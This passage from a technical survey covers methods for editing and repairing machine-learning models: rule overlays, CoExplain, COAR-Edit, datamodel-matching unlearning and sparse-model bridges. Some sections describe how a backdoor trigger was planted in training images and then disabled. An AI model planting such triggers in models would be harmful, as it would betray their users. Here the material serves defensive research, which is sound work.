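|---|---|---|---|---|
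| Breast cancer | Logistic regression | −0.008 | −0.237 | +0.030 |
| | Random forest | +0.001 | −0.215 | +0.041 |
| | LightGBM | +0.006 | −0.207 | +0.033 |
| Mushrooms | Logistic regression | +0.001 | −0.158 | +0.014 |
| | Random forest | +0.001 | −0.153 | +0.009 |
| | LightGBM | −0.017 | −0.150 | +0.009 |
| Adult Income | Logistic regression | −0.015 | −0.107 | +0.025 |
| | Random forest | +0.114 | −0.121 | +0.036 |
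| | LightGBM | +0.102 | −0.018 | +0.240 |

Alkan and colleagues conclude that FROTE did better on every dataset. It had the highest score in eight of the nine rows, but on Adult Income with a random forest, the soft overlay gained about three times as much as FROTE.

The combined score also doesn't show the trade-off between following the rules and performing well on other inputs. On the mushroom data, the hard overlay raised agreement with the rules by about 0.20, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for FROTE. But it lowered F1 on other inputs by about 0.17, while FROTE barely changed it. F1 probably fell because the overlay's procedure also reverses the answer for inputs that meet the old clause but not the new one. A hard constraint enforces that reversal even when other attributes justify the old answer.

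The random edits in this comparison were often far from anything the original model had learned, which is where Daly and colleagues expect the overlay to struggle. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about small changes, such as moving an age limit from 30 to 26. For an edit like that, the overlay takes effect immediately, and removing it restores the old behaviour. However, edits pile up, and a transformed input needs a second run of the original model. Alkan and colleagues suggest using the overlay as a temporary patch and retraining later. Running a training algorithm 200 times is practical for logistic regression but would take far too much computation for a large neural network.

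FROTE can also allow for doubt about an edit by labelling only some of the new examples according to the rule. Alkan and colleagues tested this with deliberately wrong rules in regions where the model had no training data. On the mushroom data, accuracy in those regions rose by 0.249 when 80% of the new examples followed the rule and by 0.173 when all of them did. The spread between runs was larger than either gain, so this is weak evidence for any particular percentage.

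### Translating the edited tree into network weights

The idea of writing rules into a network's weights dates from the early 1990s. Towell and Shavlik's KBANN, short for knowledge-based artificial neural networks, converted if-then rules into neurons and connections that reproduced them. It then added weak connections to other inputs and trained the network on examples, so that training could correct the rules. Shavlik also worked on TREPAN, which does the reverse by extracting a decision tree from a network.

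Chen and colleagues combine both directions in a tool called CoExplain. It fits a decision tree to a network, lets the user edit the tree, and then builds a new network that computes the same thing as the edited tree. They call this last step *parsing*.

Suppose the edited tree first asks whether an applicant is over 26 and refuses everyone who is not. It then asks whether the others earn more than 50,000, approves those who do and refuses the rest. The first layer of the new network has two neurons for each question, one for "yes" and one for "no". Let A and A′ be the yes and no neurons for age, and I and I′ those for income. The later layers combine them:

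approve = max(0, A + I − 1)

refuse = min(1, A′ + max(0, A + I′ − 1))

The expression max(0, p + q − 1) works as "and", because it equals 1 only when p and q are both 1. Adding the values of the paths that lead to the same answer and capping the sum at 1 works as "or". For a 28-year-old who earns 60,000, A and I are 1 while A′ and I′ are 0, so "approve" is 1 and "refuse" is 0. If the same person earns 40,000, "approve" is 0 and "refuse" is 1.

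Chen and colleagues call this conversion exact, which is true when every neuron in the first layer outputs 0 or 1. But to make the network trainable, they replace the sharp step at each limit with a smooth curve. An applicant slightly above both limits might then produce A = I = 0.6 and A′ = I′ = 0.4. "Approve" is then 0.2 and "refuse" is 0.4, so the network refuses someone whom the tree approves. With the weights in their formulas, this happens whenever an applicant exceeds both limits by less than about 0.7 units. If the engineer has rescaled the data so that one unit is one standard deviation, this could affect many applicants. Larger weights in the first layer would reduce the problem by making the curve steeper. An engineer should compare the new network with the edited tree before training it any further.

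CoExplain can then improve the network in two ways. The cautious option trains only the limits, so "age > 26" might become "age > 27" while the questions stay in place. The user can lock a limit, which is essential for a change of policy. If the bank refused people under 30 in the old decisions used for training, an unlocked limit will tend to move back towards 30.

The more drastic option trains all the weights, including those of spare neurons that CoExplain adds for this purpose. It minimises

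L = L_data + λ_b L_behaviour + λ_t L_topology

The first term penalises wrong answers on the training data. For the other two, CoExplain repeatedly fits a fresh tree to the network during training and compares it with the user's tree. The second term penalises differences in the two trees' answers. The third penalises differences in their structure, measured by *tree edit distance*, the number of insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn one tree into the other. For example, changing one limit and adding one question gives a distance of 2. Because gradients can't pass through the tree-fitting step, a separate model learns to predict the distance from the network's weights. Users set λ_b and λ_t with two sliders.

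CoExplain builds the new network from the edited tree, without using the original's weights. The new network therefore lacks anything the tree left out, unless further training recovers it. This makes CoExplain closer to replacing the original than to repairing it, although the replacement is also a network that can learn from data.

PROPEL (Verma and colleagues, 2019) also alternates between a readable form and a neural one. It trains policies (functions that choose actions) for tasks such as driving a simulated racing car. It adds a neural correction to a readable program, improves the combination by training, and then fits a new program to imitate the result. After several rounds, the user keeps the program rather than the network, unlike in CoExplain.

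### What the user study measured

Chen and colleagues tested CoExplain with 43 people recruited at a university, aged 19 to 30. The tasks were to predict income, house prices and heart disease from four or five attributes. For each task, the researchers split the data into two groups with different patterns. They trained a network on one group and gave participants a guideline rule derived from the other, so the network and the participants began with conflicting knowledge. Fifteen participants could only read the network's tree, 14 edited rules by hand, and 14 edited them with CoExplain's suggestions.

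| | Read only | Edited by hand | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the guideline's data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Accuracy on the network's original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Tree edit distance from the guideline | 13.74 | 3.13 | 6.64 |
| Editing time | – | 7.18 minutes | 3.36 minutes |

Compared with reading alone, CoExplain raised accuracy by 26.2 points on the guideline's data and lowered it by 9.0 on the original data. Its suggestions halved the editing time and recovered about half of the accuracy that hand editing lost on the original data. The effect on guideline accuracy depended strongly on the task, and the overall difference between the three groups was not statistically significant.

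Editing also helped people predict the network's answers. On heart disease, when participants could see the tree, they predicted correctly 93.9% of the time with CoExplain and 92.8% after editing by hand, compared with 74.4% for those who could only read it.

The study is weaker as evidence about repair. Participants received the guideline rule as a starting point, so they could do well on the guideline's data by leaving it mostly unchanged, without finding and correcting a fault in the network's own tree. The researchers also did not count how many of the network's decisions changed as intended and how many changed by accident. Participants accepted about 90% of CoExplain's suggested edits, but this doesn't show that the suggestions were good. One participant explained, "I think the AI will just give me a better one."

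Chen and colleagues also compared CoExplain with fine-tuning the network on examples labelled according to the guideline. On heart disease, fine-tuning needed 148 labelled examples to match CoExplain. At 6.6 seconds per label, a person would need about 16 minutes to label them. But the researchers generated the labels automatically from the guideline tree, and anyone who has already written down a rule can do the same, so CoExplain saves this time only when an expert would otherwise label cases by hand.

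### Editing a surrogate with no route back

DeforestVis lets people edit the surrogate but goes no further. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues call its one-question trees *stumps*. An algorithm called AdaBoost adds the stumps one at a time, concentrating on examples that the earlier ones got wrong. Each stump has a vote of

α = log((1 − err) / err)

where err is its error rate. A stump that is wrong 10% of the time has a vote of about 2.2, and one that is wrong half the time has a vote of 0. On a breast cancer dataset, three stumps reproduced more than 97% of the original's predictions.

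In Chatzimparmpas and colleagues' demonstration of DeforestVis, a user moves one stump's threshold from 0.15 to 0.25 because several benign cases fall on the wrong side. The change also puts some malignant cases on the benign side. The tool shows both effects, but only in the surrogate. The researchers at one point describe their workflow as a way to fine-tune the original model's decisions, but they state in their discussion of limitations that the tool has no mechanism for this.

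The display also makes repair harder because it shows the true label and the surrogate's prediction for each test case, but not the original model's prediction. A user who corrects an error may be fixing a mistake the original never made. One of the five experts the researchers interviewed suggested adding the original's predictions.

An engineer could carry the edit back to the original model by relabelling and retraining, as in the loan example. It would be safer to relabel only the inputs where the edit changed the surrogate's answer, because relabelling everything would also teach the original the surrogate's other mistakes.

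### Why these methods need named attributes

Each of these ways of carrying an edit back depends on attributes that a person can name and software can change separately. The overlay changes only an applicant's age. FROTE needs a sensible midpoint between two examples, and CoExplain needs a number to compare with each limit. A table with columns for age, income and education meets all these requirements. The number of columns also matters. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues estimate that DeforestVis can handle several tens of attributes, and say experts usually do not want to reason about thousands of attributes without a clear meaning.

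Free text has no such columns. Suppose an applicant writes, "I turned 28 in March and finished my degree four years ago." To apply the overlay, software would have to find the age, change it and adjust every other detail that depends on it. FROTE would have to generate a letter halfway between two others. If the fault is a rude tone or an invented fact, there may be no attribute to write a rule about.

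Tables have a milder version of the same problem because columns depend on one another. If the overlay adds three years to an applicant's age but not to their years of employment, the resulting row may be unlike anything in the original model's training data, which makes that model's answer less reliable.

One way around this is to extract named attributes first. Chen and colleagues demonstrate this on electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Separate software measures features such as the duration of parts of each heartbeat, and CoExplain trains a network and a tree on those measurements. A doctor could then edit a rule about duration, which would change how the network uses that measurement but could not correct errors in the measuring software.

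## Using a fitted approximation to choose which parts of the model to change

A fitted approximation doesn't need named attributes, so it can guide repairs to models that process photographs or free text. Two such methods are COAR, which predicts the effect of switching off parts of the network, and datamodel matching, which predicts the effect of removing training examples. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) groups COAR and datamodels as linear approximations. Both score each part or example and add up the scores to estimate the effect of removing several.

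### Scoring each component

COAR, short for component attribution via regression, is the method that Shah and colleagues used to score the filters of an image classifier. For each image, it predicts the *margin*, which is the logit of the right class minus the highest logit of any other class. A positive margin means that the classifier is right. The prediction is

margin ≈ b + sum of the scores w of all components left on

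where b is a constant. They fitted b and the scores by linear regression to 100,000 runs of a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a random 5% of its filters switched off each time. COAR only has to run the network and never needs a gradient.

In an invented example, a network has four filters and gets an image wrong. An engineer runs it five times.

| Filters switched off | Margin |
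|---|---|
| A | −3 |
| B | 3 |
| A and C | −4 |
| B and D | 2 |
| C and D | −3 |

The only values that fit all five runs are b = −1 and scores of 2 for A, −4 for B, 1 for C and 1 for D. With every filter on, the predicted margin is −1 + 2 − 4 + 1 + 1 = −1, so the classifier is wrong. The formula also covers combinations the engineer never tried. With A and B off, for instance, the margin should be −1 + 1 + 1 = 1.

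### Choosing what to switch off

COAR-Edit turns the scores into a fix. The engineer collects *target* images, where the behaviour should change, and *reference* images, where it should stay the same, and computes COAR scores for all of them. Each component then gets the value

τ = (μ_T − μ_R) / √(σ_T² / n_T + σ_R² / n_R)

where μ is the component's average score, σ² is the variance of its scores, n is the number of images, and T and R stand for target and reference. To raise the margins on the target images, COAR-Edit zeroes the k components with the lowest τ. To lower them, it zeroes those with the highest. The engineer can choose k by testing several values on separate images.

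Suppose the average scores on the reference images are 1.5 for A, 0 for B, 1.5 for C and 1 for D, with a similar spread for each. Subtracting these averages from the target scores gives 0.5, −4, −0.5 and 0, so COAR-Edit switches off B. The target margin rises from −1 to 3, and the reference margins should stay about the same on average.

The formula's weakness is that it compares the two averages without requiring the effect on the reference images to be small. If C's reference average were 6, its difference would be −5 and COAR-Edit would switch off C before B, lowering the target margin by 1 and the reference margins by 6. An engineer should therefore check both averages as well as τ.

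### Results on five kinds of fault

Shah and colleagues tried COAR-Edit on five problems, including two versions of the third.

| Repair | Components zeroed | Result on the targets | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one photo of a pen labelled "keyboard" | 3 of 22,720 | Wrong to right | Average margin unchanged |
| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 of 22,720 | Accuracy 66% to 20% | Overall accuracy preserved |
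| Help the worst-served group, Waterbirds | 210 of 22,720 | Accuracy 64% to 83% | Average accuracy did not fall |
| Help the worst-served group, CelebA | 26 of 22,720 | Accuracy 47% to 85% | Test accuracy fell by 5% |
| Disable a backdoor | 25 of about 2,300 | Accuracy 37% to 84% | Changed by at most 1% |
| Resist misleading text in images | 300 of 82,944 | Accuracy 51% to 89% | Unchanged on images without the text |

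Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and classifiers tend to classify the bird by its background. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photos, classifiers that detect blond hair do badly on blond men. To create the backdoor, the researchers added a small blue square to half of the training images of airplanes, which made the network label other pictures with the square as airplanes too. In the last test, a word such as "taxi" placed on a picture of a household object changed the predicted label. The researchers chose the components using computer-generated text, but the repair also raised accuracy on photographs of real written labels from 54% to 86%.

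These repairs needed few labelled images. To forget the chain-link fence, for example, the researchers used 10 target images and 50 reference images.

The method looks less useful for correcting single errors. Shah and colleagues made a separate edit for every mistake the model made on the ImageNet validation set, and the median edit lowered accuracy by up to 0.2%. The set has 50,000 images, so correcting one could leave 100 fewer classified correctly overall. In the pen example, the average margin hardly moved, but the margins of other images with pen-like objects changed the most, in both directions. An engineer who checks only the average could miss side effects on similar images.

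Zeroing a component is also a blunt change, and Shah and colleagues think it is probably not the best way to edit a model. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) instead compare a corrupted image with a cleaned copy, find the layer most responsible for the difference in output, and add a small correction to that layer's weights. On one classifier with a backdoor, using a single cleaned image cut the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 0.7%, while overall accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.4%. Fine-tuning one layer on 20 cleaned images left the success rate at 9.7%.

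On Waterbirds, however, Yang and colleagues' edit raised accuracy for the worst-served group only from 62.9% to 69.2%, a third of the gain from COAR-Edit. The two teams used different networks, and Yang and colleagues' version may have been harder to repair, since a training method designed for this problem reached just 63.6% in their tests.

### Cheaper ways to score components

At 100,000 runs per image, COAR runs the network 5.1 million times to score one misclassified photo and 50 reference photos, although the reference scores can be reused for later repairs. Shah and colleagues found that, on a smaller classifier, a fifth of the runs gave predictions that were nearly as good.

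Later researchers have looked for ways to reduce the computation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) fits one function that works for new examples, instead of a separate function for each. It scores parts of the input, so using it to score network components would require adapting it. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, estimate the effects of all components from gradients and then measure a few effects exactly. On a single prompt, the errors of many estimates have the same sign, so they can use the exact measurements to correct the other estimates. This lowered the error by up to 26% compared with using the same amount of computation to check the largest estimates.

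*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) applies to language models a score that takes even less compute, because it needs neither gradients nor trial removals. It multiplies the size of each weight by the size of the inputs that reach it, once for safe outputs and once for unsafe ones, and uses the results to choose which weights to remove. But a weight can receive large inputs without having much effect on the answer, so the score is weaker evidence of what removing the weight will do.

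### Predicting a model that never saw certain data

Sometimes the fault comes from poisoned, outdated or private examples in the training data. *Machine unlearning* tries to make a model behave as if it had never trained on a chosen *forget set*. Retraining from scratch without those examples achieves this but takes a lot of compute. A common shortcut is gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the forget set.

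Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, point out that nobody knows how much worse the model should do on the forgotten data. A retrained model might still recognise a forgotten picture of a dog because it has seen many similar dogs, so gradient ascent can easily go too far. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) also finds the approach fragile and suggests that similarities between the forgotten and remaining data may be a central cause.

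Datamodel matching first predicts the outputs of the retrained model, which gives fine-tuning something to aim at. A *datamodel* is a linear function like COAR's, with training examples in place of components. To fit one, Georgiev and colleagues train many models on random halves of the training data and record each model's output for an image x. Regression then gives every training example i a score β_i(x), which estimates how much its presence adds to that output. If f(x) is the original's output, the predicted output after retraining is

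h(x) = f(x) − sum of β_i(x) over the forget set

Suppose the original gives "dog" a logit of 5.0 on some image, and the forget set contains three examples with scores of 1.2, 0.6 and −0.3. The scores add up to 1.5, so the retrained model's logit should be about 3.5. Georgiev and colleagues calculate such targets for the forget set and for a sample of the remaining data, then fine-tune the original to bring its outputs close to them. This fine-tuning resembles distillation, except that the teacher's outputs are predicted.

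### Comparison with full retraining

Georgiev and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers with 10 and 17 classes. They repaired 100 models, retrained another 100 without the forget set, and compared the two groups' margins on each image. They first tried an idealised version that fine-tunes on the retrained models' true outputs. This version came close to full retraining with less than 5% of the computation, while training from scratch needed more than 60% to do as well on the forget set. Fine-tuning on predicted outputs instead worked nearly as well.

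Accuracy on the remaining data did not fall. But for some of those images, the repaired models' outputs still differed from the retrained models' outputs, perhaps because fine-tuning had undone some of the original model's overfitting.

The 5% excludes the computation needed to fit the predictor. The main experiments used 20,000 models, each trained on half of the data. If half the data takes half the computation, this equals 10,000 full trainings. Georgiev and colleagues found that 1,000 models were enough for effective unlearning, which still equals 500 full trainings. Each deletion saves about 95% of a retraining, so a predictor fitted with 1,000 models would save computation overall after about 530 deletions. However, they tested only one deletion at a time and expect that the predictor may need adjusting after many.

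TRAK, an existing method that estimates the scores from gradients, took about a thousandth of the computation. The resulting repair was less accurate but still beat earlier unlearning methods. According to Georgiev and colleagues, even the most efficient predictors take at least roughly as much computation as training the original, so an engineer with a single deletion to make might as well retrain.

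*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) gives tighter limits on the errors of gradient-based predictors. This matters for privacy because unlearning methods with formal guarantees add random noise to the model, and they need less noise when the predictor is more accurate. The main results are for convex models, whose training has no misleading local optima. For other models, such as neural networks, the theory shows that a suitable solution exists near the predicted one, but doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

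Matching outputs may also leave traces of the forgotten data in the weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a language model until its outputs closely matched those of a model that had never seen the forget set. When they then trained both models on that set, the fine-tuned model learned it much faster. A randomly initialised model trained to match the same outputs did not have this problem. A datamodel predicts only outputs, so it does not capture whatever remains in the weights. Datamodel matching may therefore be enough to correct a classifier's predictions, but it is risky when someone could later fine-tune the model to recover dangerous or private material.

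### When effects do not add up

Suppose two filters detect the same thing and either one is enough. Switching off one has no effect, but switching off both lowers the margin by 4. If COAR switches off a random 5% of filters in each run, each filter's partner is off about 5% of the time. The regression therefore gives each filter a score of about 0.2 and predicts that switching off both will lower the margin by only 0.4.

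Shah and colleagues measured how well COAR's predictions matched the true outputs for new random selections of components. The first row of the table is for an image classifier. GPT-2 and Phi-2 are language models.

| Model | Share switched off when fitting | Correlation at each share switched off when testing |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10% | 0.74 at 10%, 0.70 at 12.5%, 0.68 at 15% |
| GPT-2 | 2.5% | 0.89 at 1%, 0.85 at 2.5%, 0.83 at 5% |
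| Phi-2 | 2.5% | 0.66 at 1%, 0.66 at 2.5%, 0.58 at 5% |

The predictions get worse gradually as more components are removed. For the image classifier, COAR explains about 55% of the variation in the margin when 10% of components are removed and 46% when 15% are removed, based on the squared correlations. The rest is due partly to non-additive effects and partly to errors from the limited number of runs.

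Measuring components one at a time and adding up their effects works less well than COAR. On the ImageNet classifier with 5% of the filters off, it gave a correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.65 for COAR, probably because COAR measures each filter's effect while others are missing too.

These tests chose components at random, but a repair chooses components that affect the same behaviour. Such components seem more likely to compensate for one another when some are switched off, so the errors could be larger. However, the repairs by Shah and colleagues switched off at most about 1% of components.

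Recent work on language models gives more reason for caution. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes how later components adjust when a researcher removes an earlier one (an *ablation*), so the behaviour partly survives and the removed component looks less important than it was. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backups among attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. It removes the main heads for a task and checks which others become more important than in the intact model. This method scored 0.941 at identifying backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.665. The test covered one model and one task.

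*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that reason step by step, the effects of single neurons cancel out so much that researchers cannot measure importance for groups smaller than about 100 neurons. Removing neurons according to their effect on the final answer token destroyed the models' reasoning accuracy but barely changed how well they predicted ordinary text. An engineer who checked only text prediction for side effects would have missed the damage.

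One response is to model combinations directly, as *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* (2026) proposes for networks that classify particle jets. This is difficult because 22,720 filters form about 258 million pairs. An engineer could instead use COAR to find 25 candidates and test their 300 pairs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) suggests a stricter test that searches for the most damaging combinations of removals. Many components that had looked unimportant turned out to matter under that test.

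Datamodels depend on the same assumption. Georgiev and colleagues found that they needed to "model interactions" between examples, by which they mean that removing one training image affects predictions on other images. They still add those effects up. Shrinking all the scores by about 10% slightly improved the results, which may mean that the sums overstate the effect of removing several examples. Training more models kept improving predictions for random halves of the data, but the gains diminished for the forget sets, which were much smaller and often consisted of similar images.

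Errors of this kind are easier to catch with COAR-Edit than with datamodel matching. An engineer using COAR-Edit can zero the chosen components in a copy of the original model, measure its behaviour, and try another set if the result is poor. With datamodel matching, the engineer can check the datamodel's prediction only by retraining the model, which the method is meant to avoid.

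## Editing interpretable features and mapping the change into the original network

COAR-Edit selects filters to switch off without anyone needing to know what they detect. An engineer could instead look for a *feature*, an internal number that tracks something a person can name, such as whether text is inside double quotation marks. If the surrogate has such a feature, the engineer can change it and then work out which activations or weights in the original correspond to it.

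### Why a network of mostly zeros is easier to read

In an ordinary *dense* network, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron takes input from many others and passes its result to many more. One suspected reason people can't read such networks is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. In the weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, each neuron has only a few connections. Spreading a concept widely would use up connections needed elsewhere, so training tends to keep the concept in one place.

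The researchers train these models on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They start with a dense network and gradually lower the number of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. For each of 20 simple tasks that require choosing between two continuations, they search for the smallest set of nodes (neurons and other individual values inside the network) that can still do the task. They call this set and its connections a *circuit* and test it by freezing all the other nodes at their average values.

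One sparse model uses a circuit of just 12 nodes and 9 connections to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early layer computes two numbers at the opening mark. The first indicates a quotation mark of either kind, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model chooses. Freezing everything else barely affects performance on the task, while removing the circuit severely harms it.

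Circuits differ in how many connections they have to the rest of the network. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41, while six components in a circuit that counts nested brackets have 283. An edit to a component with many connections can cause side effects in more ways.

The bracket circuit is also faulty because it averages its signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list dilutes the signal. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the sparse model would close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. A sparse surrogate can therefore share a dense model's fault, but an engineer still wouldn't know from this which of the dense model's activations to change.

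### Bridges between a sparse model and a dense one

Gao and colleagues train a new sparse model alongside an existing dense one and connect them with *bridges*. Each layer of a language model contains an attention block, made up of attention heads, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. One bridge sits before every block. Each bridge has an *encoder*, which converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a *decoder*, which converts them back. The encoder is a linear map followed by a step that keeps only the largest values, while the decoder is linear throughout.

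Let h_d and h_s be the dense and sparse activations at some block, f the encoder and g the decoder. Training minimises four terms:

- The ordinary language-modelling loss makes the sparse model good at predicting the next token by itself.
- A translation loss penalises the difference between f(h_d) and h_s, and between g(h_s) and h_d, relative to the size of the activations.
- A dense-to-sparse loss runs the dense model up to the block, encodes its activations and lets the sparse model finish. It penalises any difference between the resulting probabilities and the dense model's own.
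- A sparse-to-dense loss starts in the sparse model, decodes its activations and lets the dense model finish, with the same comparison at the end.

The translation loss isn't enough by itself, because a small activation error can have a large effect if it lies in a direction that determines the answer. The sparse-to-dense loss is the closest match to a repair, since carrying back an edit means decoding it and running the rest of the dense model on the result.

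Ideally, the two models would be interchangeable at every block. The four layers contain eight blocks, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to choose which model runs each block. Training covers only the combinations that switch between the models once.

None of the four terms compares how the models respond to an edit. The decoder learns to translate activations from ordinary text, which includes strings in both kinds of quotation mark. Because it is linear, it should also translate the full difference between the activations for two such strings reasonably well. But an edit to one node reproduces only part of that difference, and the dense model may depend on the rest.

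### Carrying one edit across a bridge

The procedure has four steps:

1. Find the circuit for the task in the sparse model.
2. Choose a node by hand that matters to the task and appears to represent the feature.
3. Run the sparse model on the given prompt and on a matching prompt with the other value of the feature. At each token, subtract the node's first activation from its second.
4. Translate the difference with the decoder and add the result to the dense model's activations at that token.

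The shift at a token is

shift = s × (a′ − a) × ρ × d

where a is the node's activation on the given prompt, a′ its activation on the matching prompt, and d the row of the decoder matrix that belongs to the node. The steering strength s runs from 0, for no change, to 1, for the full difference. The factor ρ is needed because the bridges learn to translate activations before the model rescales them to a standard size, but the edit takes place afterwards. It removes the difference in scale that the decoder learned.

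Suppose a node's activation is 2 at a double quotation mark and −1 at a single one. The prompt has a double mark, and the engineer wants the dense model to treat it as a single one, so a′ − a is −3. In a toy dense model with four activations, let d be (1, 0, −0.4, 0.2). If the dense activations are typically twice as large as the sparse ones before rescaling, ρ is 0.5. At full strength, the shift is

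1 × (−3) × 0.5 × (1, 0, −0.4, 0.2) = (−1.5, 0, 0.6, −0.3)

If the dense model's activations at the mark were (1.2, 0.3, 0.4, −0.5), they become (−0.3, 0.3, 1.0, −0.8), and the dense model continues from these values. At half strength, the shift is half as large. The dense model's activations don't shift at tokens where the node has the same activation in both prompts.

The dense model's weights never change, so the edit lasts for a single run. For the next prompt, the engineer has to run the sparse model on another matching pair. Using the same difference for every prompt would avoid this and turn the decoded vector into an ordinary steering direction.

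### Two demonstrations

Gao and colleagues tried this on two tasks with one four-layer dense model, and trained a separate four-layer sparse model for each task.

In the first, they gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they changed a node that distinguishes single from double quotation marks, located at the input to the last attention block. When they applied the translated change to the dense model, its probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply.

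The second task used a node at the input to the last MLP block. Its activation is strongly negative throughout lines that begin with "if", "while" or "except", which end in a colon in Python. The prompt ended with "return True", so a new line should come next. When the researchers moved the node towards its value for "while True", the dense model's probability of writing a colon rose, though less steeply than in the first task. They describe this as consistent with a partial edit of the dense model's representation.

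Gao and colleagues give the sizes of these effects only as curves on logarithmic scales, which run from about 0.01 to 1 for the quotation mark and from about 0.0001 to 1 for the colon. Such a scale can make a minor change in behaviour look large. If the probability of a colon rose from 0.001 to 0.1, that would be a hundredfold increase, but the model would still write something else 90% of the time. The curves show that the edits push the dense model in the intended direction, but they do not give a transfer rate over many prompts. The researchers also did not report how the edits affected unrelated code.

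In both cases, the edit made the dense model less likely to give a correct answer. This is a reasonable test of whether the bridge works, but it isn't a repair. To repair a real fault, an engineer would first have to find out whether the sparse model had learned that fault, and then make the change permanent.

### Cost and later work on sparse models

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing than dense ones, largely because of hardware. Graphics chips multiply solid blocks of numbers fastest, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. Gao and colleagues report that the units built for such blocks on Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip can do about 60 trillion. They do not expect weight-sparse models ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones, and they consider it infeasible to interpret a whole frontier model this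 way.

They suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusals. This would suit a repair, which usually concerns a small part of a model's behaviour. However, a surrogate trained only on refusals would help little in predicting side effects on other text, so the engineer would have to look for those in the original model.

Size is also a problem in itself. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists this as a challenge. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses larger models, with about 416 million weights, but sets at most 90% of them to zero, which leaves about 42 million or more. It also treats the level of sparsity as a factor that can affect researchers' conclusions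 about a circuit.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how often a single weight has a role a person can describe. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then tested the rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. For example, if removing a weight raises the model's loss by 0.010 and restoring it only where the rule applies leaves a rise of 0.002, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves a rise of 0.009, those places account for 10%. To pass, a rule had to recover at least 75% of the effect and apply to no more than half of the text. Restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25%.

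About 15.0% of the nonzero weights sampled from a sparse model by Gao and colleagues passed this test reliably on new text. In a second sparse model, trained on simple stories, 9.6% passed, compared with 1.5% in its dense counterpart and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed. These rates are much higher than those of dense models, but an engineer who edits a weight in a sparse model will usually have no reliable short description of what else that weight does.

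*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, starting from the dense model's own weights. It approximates a weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. The product is a sum of simple paths, each reading from a few inputs and writing to a few outputs. Fitting the matrices takes less than 1% of the data that comparable methods need to match the original equally well. After some further training of the nonzero values, the researchers replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small. They also replaced one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B.

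Yan and colleagues use the method to find circuits and did not test repairs, but it suggests a simple way to carry one back. If A_i is the column of A through which path i reads and B_i the row of B through which it writes, the engineer could remove the path from the original by using the weights

W − A_i B_i

A path that reads from three inputs and writes to four outputs would change 12 weights. Unlike a bridge, this would edit the network permanently without translating between two sets of activations. It would also leave W − AB, the part of W that the sparse matrices fail to reproduce, in the original network, so any unwanted behaviour that comes from there would remain after the edit.

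### Making a feature edit permanent

Training a *sparse autoencoder* is a way to find features with less compute. Its encoder turns a layer's activations into a list of features, most of them near zero for any one input, and its decoder reconstructs the activations from that list. A bridge's encoder and decoder do the same kind of job, and Gao and colleagues note that each bridge can be viewed as a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's activations. But an ordinary sparse autoencoder only describes what a layer contains, without simplifying the computation from one layer to the next.

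Engineers usually use such features for steering, which has to be repeated every time the model runs. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) instead uses them to change the weights of an image classifier. The main tests use ResNet-18, a small image network, and Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, including churches, golf balls and petrol pumps.

1. Run the classifier on the images and record the 512 activations that feed its last layer.
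2. Train a sparse autoencoder on them.
3. Average each feature over the images of each class to find the features that a class relies on most.
4. Check what a feature represents by generating an image that activates it strongly and by mapping which parts of real photographs activate it.
5. Rescale the weights of the last layer according to how much the feature contributes to each activation.

The last step uses

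w′_ij = w_ij × max(0, 1 ± α|c_j|)

where w_ij is the weight from activation j to class i, c_j is the feature's entry for that activation in the decoder, and α sets the strength of the edit. A minus sign suppresses the feature and a plus sign strengthens it. Because the factor depends on the activation but not on the class, it rescales the weights from that activation to every class.

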